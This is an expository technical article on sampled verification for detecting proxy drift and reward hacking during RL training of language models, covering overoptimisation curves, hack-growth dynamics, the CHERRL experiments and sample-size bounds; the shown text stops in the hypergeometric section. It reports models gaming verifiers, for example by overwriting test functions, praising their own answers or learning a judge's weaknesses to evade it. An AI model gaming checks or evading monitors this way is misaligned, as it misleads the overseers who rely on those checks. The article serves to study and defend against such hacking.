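# Sampled verification: how much checking is enough to detect drift in an optimised proxy

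## The proxy, the optimiser and the costly check

Sampled verification means running a trustworthy but expensive check on some of an AI system's outputs and relying on a cheap automatic score for the rest. It matters most while developers are training a system or selecting among its outputs, because they are then optimising for the cheap score. As the score rises, it can become a worse measure of what people want, even if it was a good one at the start. Developers have to decide how many outputs to check, which ones, and when.

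The system has four parts. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that turns prompts into outputs. The *proxy* is the cheap score given to every output. An *optimiser* changes the policy, or picks among its outputs, to raise the proxy score. A *check*, which many papers call an audit or a label, is one use of the costly, trusted verifier on one output. The proxy stands in for the *true objective*, which is what people want. *Drift* is growing divergence between the proxy and the true objective as optimisation proceeds.

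### A coding model and two test suites

The running example is a model that writes short programs. Each task comes with three quick tests, and the model earns reward when its program passes all three. Each task also has a full suite of about a hundred tests, which takes too long to run on every program. Say one training step produces 256 programs and the developers run the full suite on a random 13 of them. The *sampling rate*, b, is then about 5%.

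The proportions come from real test suites. MBPP, a public collection of small Python tasks, has 3.1 tests per task on average, and an extension called MBPP+ has 105.4. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models against each suite to see what is lost by using the shorter one. At this scale, the larger suite takes little enough compute to run on every program, so researchers can simulate checking only a sample and still measure what the sample missed.

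A *hack* is an output that the proxy accepts but that fails the true objective. Suppose a task asks for the median of a list and all three quick tests use lists of odd length. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes them, but fails the full suite's tests on lists of even length. A hack need not involve deceit, though some hacks are blatant. In a coding environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a model can write its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader then uses it.

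The *hack rate* is the share of outputs that are hacks, and it means little until one says which outputs are in the count. If 120 of the 256 programs pass the short suite and 12 of those fail the full one, the hack rate is 4.7% of all outputs and 10% of accepted outputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, report the former kind of figure, while Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, mostly work with the latter. The sampling rate needs the same care, since Li and colleagues state their budget as a share of accepted outputs. (A rejected program cannot be a hack, so a check on one is wasted if hacks are all that matter.)

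Hacks appear even before anyone trains on the tests. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results can be far wider on large software. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 systems-programming tasks with an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

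The full suite is itself a stand-in for the true objective. Experiments use it, or some other trusted "gold" score, to measure that objective, but *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) documents software fixes that pass all of the developers' own tests and are still wrong.

### How optimisation moves a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and each output receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. When the reward comes from an automatic test of correctness, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

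Several of the experiments on sampled checks use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. If 4 of 16 programs pass and each pass earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Each passing program gets a push of +0.75 and each failing one a push of −0.25. A hack that passes gets the same push as a correct program. Many implementations also divide these pushes by the spread of rewards in the group.

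For many tasks, no test exists. Developers instead collect human ratings or comparisons of outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate a new output. They use this prediction as the proxy.

*Best-of-n selection* raises the proxy score without changing the model. The system samples n outputs for a prompt, scores them all and returns the one that scores highest.

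To say how far either method has moved the outputs from where they began, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes each output than the original policy does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Best-of-n selection produces a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the original.

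The same formula also measures how easily two distributions can be distinguished by sampling, which limits how quickly an alarm can detect a change. Suppose the hack rate among all outputs jumps from 1% to 20%. Each random check then provides, on average, 0.43 nats of evidence for the new rate over the old. If the rate only doubles, from 1% to 2%, each check provides about 0.004 nats, so an alarm needs roughly 110 times as many checks.

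### Why a proxy can pass validation and still fail

Validation before training measures how often the proxy and the trusted check agree on the starting policy's outputs. Optimisation then changes the outputs the policy produces.

Suppose that, on a hard task, the starting model writes a correct program 2% of the time, a hack that passes the short suite 1% of the time, and a program that fails the suite the remaining 97%. The short suite gives the right verdict on 99% of these programs. Now suppose best-of-n selection draws 100 programs and delivers one that passes, if there is one. At least one passes in about 95% of cases, and a third of passing programs are hacks, so about 32% of the delivered programs are hacks. The model and the tests are unchanged, but selection has concentrated the outputs where the short suite makes mistakes.

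Best-of-n selection with a pass-or-fail proxy doesn't change the ratio of hacks to correct programs among accepted outputs. Reinforcement learning can change it, because the policy learns from its own outputs, and a way of passing the tests that becomes common accounts for more of the reward in the next round. In an unchecked run of the coding environment, Li and colleagues saw hacks rise from about a quarter of all outputs to an average of 53% in the last ten of 40 further steps. Researchers have also traced how a reward model's score and the gold score diverge as optimisation increases, in what they call overoptimisation curves.

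Training can teach a model to evade even an accurate evaluator, and in experiments by Wong and colleagues, an evaluator's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. They added a penalty whenever a second evaluator flagged a hack. This evaluator was either a *judge*, a cheap automatic evaluator, usually a language model, that can score every output but makes mistakes, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. For comparison, they built artificial evaluators by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The artificial evaluators with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real ones whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Random flips contain no pattern for the model to exploit, whereas the judge had consistent weaknesses, such as leniency towards hacks that came with an explanation. Blocks of explanation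 after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without the judge and in 29% with it.

Drift is not inevitable. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, and the share of wrong programs that earned reward from the short suite did not grow. On held-out tasks of the main model family, the version trained on the larger suite finished only 0.20 points ahead. The wrong programs looked like ordinary errors rather than exploits, and the untrained models already made the same ones. Before training, Zhang also scored each task by how often sampled programs passed the short suite but failed the larger one, and this score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often the task later rewarded wrong programs. Such validation can locate a proxy's weak spots. Whether training will push the policy further towards them depends on the model, the task and the length of training, so detecting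 drift requires checking the outputs produced during training.

### Estimating, raising an alarm, correcting

People run checks for different reasons, and a number that is ample for one can be useless for another.

The modest aim is to estimate an error rate, the share of this policy's outputs that are hacks. If the policy doesn't change and the checked outputs are chosen at random, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checks. If the true rate is 10%, 100 checks give a standard error of 3 percentage points and 400 checks give 1.5. These figures are almost the same whether ten thousand or ten million outputs remain unchecked.

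The developers set a *safe limit*, τ, which is the highest error rate that should not set off the *alarm*. *Onset* is the training step or output at which drift begins, by a stated criterion such as the first step at which the hack rate exceeds τ. The *detection delay* is the number of outputs or steps between onset and the alarm, and a *false alarm* is one that sounds while the rate is still within the limit. Checks made before onset measure the policy before it drifted, so the delay can be long even if the total number of checks is large. At b = 5%, the system also produces 20 outputs for each check made after onset. A more sensitive alarm shortens the delay but sounds falsely more often.

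*Correcting* the training requires still more, because the verdicts must change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues similarly distinguish between detecting that hacks exist, identifying which accepted outputs are hacks, and "selective control", which means making hacks less probable without making correct outputs less probable. Control does not require finding every hack, but the checks must push the policy away from hacks more strongly than the proxy pushes it towards them.

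An experiment by Li and colleagues separates these aims. They checked a third of accepted outputs, choosing groups at random, and penalised each hack they found. During the first five steps, about 45% of those checks found a hack, far more than any estimate or alarm would need. Hacking still grew to between 36% and 52% of all outputs in three runs. When they kept the penalty and the budget rule but checked the groups with the fewest passing programs first, hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps, and the runs used roughly half as many checks. GRPO reinforces each passing program more strongly when few in its group pass, so catching a hack in such a group has a larger effect.

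### From factory lots to costly rewards

Manufacturers faced the same trade-off in the 1920s, when the engineers Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out *acceptance sampling*. An inspector draws a set number of items from a lot, counts the defective ones, and rejects the whole lot if the count is above a fixed number. The method suits goods that are destroyed by testing or too numerous to test one by one. It became common during the Second World War, and the US military wrote it into a standard, MIL-STD-105. Other plans handle continuous production without separate lots. The statistics of acceptance sampling carry over to AI outputs as long as the policy stays fixed. During training, though, the policy adapts to its score in a way that a lathe does not adapt to an inspector's gauge.

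Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed random human checks for AI systems in a series of essays in the 2010s. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* reproduces one of them. Whenever the system needs human feedback, there is a small chance, say 0.001%, that a person reviews the case and gives an opinion, perhaps hours later. Either way, the system acts at once on its own prediction of what the person would say. One overseer can therefore cover many machines and still think at length about each case they review. Christiano argued that the probability should stay above zero because people need practice and the predictor needs data.

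The scheme depends on the system being unable to predict which decisions will be reviewed. Reviewed decisions are then a fair sample of all decisions, and good behaviour on them is evidence about the rest. A later post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connects the scheme to ordinary machine learning. But Christiano's figure assumes a strong predictor. Reviewing at that rate would catch errors very slowly, since if 1% of decisions were bad, reviewers would see one bad decision for every ten million the system made.

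*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* tried to compensate for rare checks by making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If a hack earns 1 and a check catches it one time in a hundred, any penalty above 99 gives hacking a negative expected reward. Li and colleagues show that this approach breaks down when GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group. A very large penalty also increases the spread, so the push against the offending output stops growing as the penalty rises.

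*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the idea into a research problem, *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, and credited an informal essay by one of its own authors. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on all of them. Those episodes may be chosen at random, or the agent may request the ones it would learn most from. One suggested test, a small version of the running example, was an Atari game in which the agent mostly relies on the score on the screen, seldom sees the real score, and may be able to alter the display. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. They used this feedback to build the proxy, a reward model, so testing it would have required a separate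 set of human judgements.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) defines its title problem as one in which an agent must incur a query cost to observe a reward, and aims to maximise total reward minus total query cost. The paper studies the simplest case, a repeated choice among a few options with unknown average payoffs. The worst-case loss relative to always taking the best option then grows as n^(2/3) over n rounds, compared with n^(1/2) when there is no query cost. The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop permanently, but this assumes that the payoffs never change. Under drift they do, so a developer who stops checking after good early results has no protection against later changes.

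*Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a more general model, the monitored Markov decision process, in which a separate monitor may hide the reward and the agent's actions can affect whether it sees the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same. Likewise, whether a program passes the full test suite does not depend on whether anyone runs the tests.

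*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) models a free proxy and a paid verifier together. In an arithmetic task with an exploitable reward model, training on the proxy alone cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.32. Checking 5% of responses brought accuracy to 0.98, as high as checking all of them. This does not contradict the coding experiment, where random checks on a third of accepted outputs failed, because the tasks differ and so does the use of the verdicts. Li and colleagues penalised only the hacks their random checks caught, while Wang's method used the checked responses to correct the estimated reward for the unchecked ones.

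## How drift grows, and why the proxy's scores do not show it

Optimising a proxy usually improves the true objective at first and harms it later. Early on, the proxy score and output quality rise together, and hacks are too rare to affect either much. Checks must detect the gap that opens between the two while the proxy score is still climbing.

### How the gold score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this gap. Human ratings at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold score in place of people. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against each of these proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell, while the proxy score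 kept rising.

They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If R is the gain in gold score over that policy, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for a policy that has barely moved, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse.

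Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. This gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

The gold score curve is almost flat near its peak, so the start of the decline is hard to detect. Once d passes the best-of-n peak at d*, the policy loses a fraction ((d − d*)/d*)² of its maximum gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs, and the gain there is 1.25. Raising n to 60,000 moves d to about 3.2 and loses only 7% of that gain. Checking for a fall in average quality will therefore detect little until optimisation has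 gone well past the peak.

The proxy and gold scores diverge before the gold score starts to fall. In these experiments, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues could not fit a curve to it well, while the gold score rose more and more slowly before it peaked. Comparing both scores on the same checked outputs can therefore show drift while quality is still improving.

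The curves are averages over many prompts. Single prompts are much less orderly, so a handful of checks on a few of them could suggest almost any trend. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score almost four times as high and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

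The average trend was predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, roughly tracks how long training has run. However, d is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning reaches the same improvement at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the policy moved less far along the same curve.

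The hump also appears when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that adjust a model directly from pairs of better and worse answers, such as direct preference optimisation. They trained models to write summaries and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and runs with loose KL limits often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Under two of the three methods, a model's accuracy at ranking the answer pairs was almost uncorrelated with the quality of its summaries, and the training loss predicted quality no better.

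*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of data behind the proxy to these laws, using a simplified model in which rewards follow a normal distribution. The achievable gain then grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of preference comparisons available for training the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. While K is below log M, the gain grows in proportion to √K, which is d, and this explains the straight early part of the older curves. Once K passes roughly log M, the gain levels off because further optimisation has no more information to use. Ten times as many comparisons therefore increase the useful KL divergence by at most about 2.3 nats.

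In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold score, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain closely followed √log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, while M and √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted equally well. The result concerns the height of the peak, so it doesn't replace the older formulas for the decline. The researchers also selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

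The peak depends on the proxy's training data, which matters for planning checks. Collecting more of that data beforehand postpones the decline, but the delay grows only slowly with the amount of data. The new theory doesn't cover labels on the current policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the reward model k times along the way would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up.

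### How hacks displace correct outputs

A pass-or-fail proxy, such as the short test suite, makes it possible to track the outputs themselves instead of an average score. Moya and colleagues sort the outputs into correct outputs (G), hacks (H) and rejected outputs (N), and work out how training moves probability between these groups. They assume that the proxy accepts every correct output, and they approximate the uneven steps of real training with a smooth path that always moves in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

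Let p be the share of all outputs that the proxy accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The log odds of hacks against correct outputs are z = log(q/(1 − q)). For each group, let s be the gradient of its log probability, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that group more common. Then

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

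The last term is the *hack bias*. An accepted hack earns the same reward as a correct program, so hacks affect the parameter update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. This term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with q, so as the share of hacks rises, the term pushes it up more strongly.

The other term in the brackets is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones favours hacks even more. In the median example, a model that learns to sort the list and pick an element from the middle becomes more likely to write both the right program and the flawed one. If the flawed program is easier to write, its probability may grow faster. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it slows the growth of hacks relative to correct outputs. Hacks become more likely relative to correct outputs when q exceeds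 −(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N)/‖s_H − s_G‖².

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible outputs, one from each group, with a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the tipping point is a hack share of one half. At 30% the bracket is −0.4, so hacks lose ground. At 60% it is +0.2 and at 80% it is +0.6, so hacks gain ground. A real network shares its parameters among all outputs, so its tipping point can lie elsewhere and move during training. If leakage is positive, hacks gain ground at any share above zero.

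The equation also explains why hacking can seem to arrive suddenly. The share q changes at a rate of q(1 − q) times dz/dt. Even if the log odds rose at a steady pace, q would take about as long to go from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. The growing hack bias tends to speed up the second rise. This describes the policy at one moment, though. The gradients change as the model learns, and growth can stall or reverse.

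Correct outputs can increase even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted outputs. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 60% of programs while the share of hacks among accepted programs rises from 10% to 30%. Correct accepted programs still increase from 36% to 42% of all programs. If the hack share had risen to 50%, they would have fallen to 30%. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls exactly when the loss from the shift towards hacks outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. In one of their simulations, reward and correctness both improved when hacks started at 10% of accepted outputs. When hacks started at 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and when they started at 50%, it declined throughout.

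They saw the extreme case in a small language model. It had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended correctly and was wrong before that, so copying it earned the reward. The model began with a training mixture that contained as many hacks as correct answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts and 2.2% were correct. (A correction that used checks reversed the decline.)

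### When hacking begins: the CHERRL experiments

The growth equation applies to hacks that the policy already produces. How long a policy takes to find a hack is hard to study in ordinary training, because nobody knows the true quality of every output or the step at which hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the flaw themselves. In their training environment, CHERRL, a language-model judge scores open-ended answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric.

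The proxy in CHERRL is the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge finds a planted feature in the answer. The ordinary score alone serves as the gold score. On a sample of answers, it differed from the researchers' own ratings by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers planted four features: particular words, warm or polite phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They tried each on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions to follow, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Each of the eight runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO.

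To date the onset, they tracked the average gap between the proxy and gold scores and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the planted feature. Onset was the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, exceeded their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range. Hacking developed in six of the eight runs.

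| Dataset and planted feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, polite phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

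The odds ratio measures how closely a feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no connection, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Hacking tended to begin later where the ratio was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, so the policy drifts towards such a feature without having to find the bonus separately. The pattern is rough, since there were only six runs and the one with the highest ratio was the third to start hacking. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the start of hacking for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

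Once hacking began, the rate of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every hacking run except the one with a fixed layout. On HealthBench, the prevalence of the planted words went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The measured onset also depends heavily on the criterion. In the layout run, prevalence first passed 20% at step 171, but the official onset was at step 301.

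Self-praise did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction following, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus and 31.7 before training. On HealthBench the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. But a second automatic evaluator can miss the same fault. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct model that praised itself did better than the one trained without the bonus.

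Two runs, polite phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking, and their proxy and gold scores stayed close together throughout. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in answers of that kind for the policy to come across them, and training can't reinforce something the policy never produces. They think the policy might still find the bonus in a much longer run, but they haven't tested this.

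They also built an AI agent to find the onset from training logs. It could read the step number, the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the proxy score, but not the gold score or the bonus. In its successful searches, the agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, and measured how often the suspected feature appeared at various steps. It then narrowed the search to the stretch where the feature became common. The agent found hacking in all six runs. Its errors in estimating the onset totalled 120 steps, 82 of them in the slow layout run. Four of its estimates fell within the range given by the 12 threshold pairs, and the other two missed that range by five and six steps.

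General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also found hacking in every run, but their errors totalled between 198 and 420 steps. Simpler monitors judged three answers, along with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. They missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the proxy score did not help.

These results are limited evidence that such an agent could replace checks, for two reasons. The agent worked with the log of a finished run, so it dated the onset but did not raise an alarm during training. The evaluation also used only the six runs that contained hacking and left out the two that did not, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

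### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training data, however careful, can always reveal hacks unless it also uses some information about correctness. This is true even when the data include every prompt, output and proxy verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step.

Two training runs could start from the same model and use the same random numbers, but differ in whether the programs that pass the short test suite are all correct or include some hacks. At the first step, both runs draw the same task and the same program, and the short suite returns the same verdict, so the model changes in the same way. The same is true of every later step. The two runs therefore leave identical records, because nothing in the training process depends on which programs are really correct.

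If the random numbers vary, the records are no longer identical, but they have the same distribution in both worlds, so any alarm that uses only the record goes off equally often in each. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, which makes it no better than an alarm that goes off at random at the same rate. Training for longer or running the same short suite more times does not change this.

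Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues prove this by taking a world with both hacks and correct outputs and swapping the labels of everything the proxy accepts. The record stays the same, but for any accepted program, a verdict that is right in one world is wrong in the other. A monitor must therefore have an error probability of at least one half in one of the two worlds.

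The same swap limits selective control. An update that makes hacks less likely in one world makes correct outputs less likely in the swapped world. The record doesn't show which world is real, so no rule based on it can guarantee success in both.

A KL penalty is one such rule. It keeps the hack rate within √(KL/2) of its starting value. This bound allows a change of up to 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02 nats, and any change at all at 2 nats. The penalty also applies to improvements, so if training has made correct outputs more common, pulling the policy back towards its starting point can bring hacks back.

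Rui Wang, who ran the arithmetic experiment with sparse checks, proves a related result for a learner that sees the proxy and can also accept a penalty to discover hidden facts before it acts. Suppose a door is safe to open only when two sensors agree, or only when they disagree, and the learner isn't told which. However often it reads both sensors, it can't determine which rule holds without checking what happens after a door is opened.

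Two worlds can look the same to the learner under every policy, even though success in one means failure in the other. A policy's average success in the two worlds then adds up to at most 1, so it is one half or lower in at least one of them. If the best policy in each world has the same average success, V*, then in one of the worlds a learner that never checks an outcome has at least an even chance of falling short of the best policy by at least V* − 1/2. If V* is 0.9, that shortfall is at least 0.4.

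Wang also bounds the possible loss using the proxy's error in validation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error on a reference policy, and let C limit a new policy's chi-squared divergence from that reference. The policy that maximises the proxy within this limit is at most 2σ√C worse than the best one available. In the worst case, a learner that chooses between two policies without checking any outcomes has an expected loss of at least σ√C/(2√2), however many episodes it observes. For σ = 0.1 and C = 4, these bounds are 0.4 and about 0.07.

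### How an agent can still find hacks in the logs

These proofs seem to conflict with CHERRL, where an agent without any correctness labels dated the onset quite well. The proofs' assumptions explain the apparent conflict, and some of them matter much more than others.

The growth equation assumes smooth, noise-free training. Real training takes finite steps from random samples, and the optimiser rescales those steps, so the equation is only a guide. The argument about identical records holds for any training procedure that uses only the record and random numbers. It holds even if the proxy rejects some correct outputs, because that only adds to the worlds one has to consider. But it requires the verifier to stay the same. If developers add a test for lists of even length halfway through, the new verdicts give them fresh information about correctness.

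The theorems of Moya and colleagues depend on the assumption that any accepted output might be right or wrong. They therefore have to cover the case in which every program that computes the median is a hack and every flawed program is correct, which anyone who understands the task can rule out. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can make detection possible. They prove only that no guarantee covers every possible labelling, so a monitor could still succeed on a particular task. Wang similarly notes that checks are unnecessary when the other observations already determine the outcome.

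CHERRL's agent had this kind of knowledge. On VerInstruct, the planted words were variations on "empower", and they spread through the high-scoring answers in the log. Training is supposed to change the answers, so the spread alone didn't make the words a fault. But the agent also had the rubric and a language model's general idea of a good answer, and by that standard the repetition looked like a trick. If the people who wanted the answers had liked the word, the log could have been the same, and the agent's alarm would have been false.

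That possibility is less far-fetched for health questions. One of the HealthBench runs rewarded closing lines such as those inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more, which many readers would consider polite. The simpler monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, perhaps because polite endings and reassurance look normal in a medical answer when read one at a time. The agent did better by comparing answers across training, but it still had to judge that the change was for the worse, and its standard of quality could be mistaken.

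The planted features in CHERRL also leave visible marks in the text. Wang and colleagues warn that subtler hacks may need a stronger outside evaluation or human help. A program that returns the middle element of a sorted list as the median looks like ordinary code, and it could become more common without any visible change in style. To find the error, the agent would have to check the program itself by working out the result for a list of even length, rather than just read the log.

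## How many checks reveal a given error rate

Running the full test suite on a program can reveal whether it is a hack, which a training log can't always do. The number of programs the developers need to test depends on how common hacks are and on what they want to conclude. The simplest case is a single batch of outputs from a fixed policy, with outputs chosen at random for checking. Suppose also that every check gives the right verdict, although real test suites and human reviewers sometimes err.

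### Finding at least one hack

Let p be the hack rate among the outputs that the developers might check, and n the number of checks. A single check misses with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one hack is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one hack in n checks at a hack rate of p, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, this is roughly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The exact figures are 59 checks for a hack rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

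In the running example, the developers check 13 of the 256 programs from each training step. If 5% of programs are hacks, they have a 49% chance of finding at least one in a given step. At 1%, the chance is 12%. If the rate held steady, they would need five steps to collect 59 checks, 23 steps to collect 299, and 231 steps to collect 2,995.

Checking only programs that passed the short suite is more likely to reveal a hack. In the earlier case of 12 hacks among 120 passing programs, 13 random checks find at least one hack 47% of the time when drawn from all 256 programs and 76% of the time when drawn from the 120 that passed.

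Hacks can be far rarer than this before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a small model and looked for 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer that can fool a language-model judge. They found 19 such answers. Simple rules could recognise these patterns, so the researchers could scan every answer. Without such rules, someone checking a random sample would have needed about 27,600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

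### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose n checks find no hacks. The true rate could still be above zero, and the same formula limits how far. The largest p that gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It gives a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. After 13 clean checks the exact bound is 21%, so a single clean step in the running example rules out only higher rates.

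*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether language models could produce a particular word, which raises the same problem. If a model gives a word in 10% of its answers, the word will be missing from a sample of 20 answers about 12% of the time. If the word never appears in 20 answers, the upper bound on its true rate is still about 14%. Halving that bound takes about twice as many checks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same kind of bound to public collections of prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%.

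Kaur also works out how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs between two possible error rates, using the ratio of the chances of a clean sample under each. A run of 520 clean checks multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14. For 0.05% over 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, because a clean sample is likely at either rate. A clean sample is therefore much weaker evidence against rare hacks than against common ones.

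### Why the number of checks matters more than the share

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n doesn't contain the size of the batch. Strictly, it should, because developers don't check the same output twice, and each clean check slightly raises the share of hacks among the outputs that remain. If a batch of N outputs contains K hacks, the exact probability that n checks find none comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

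C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

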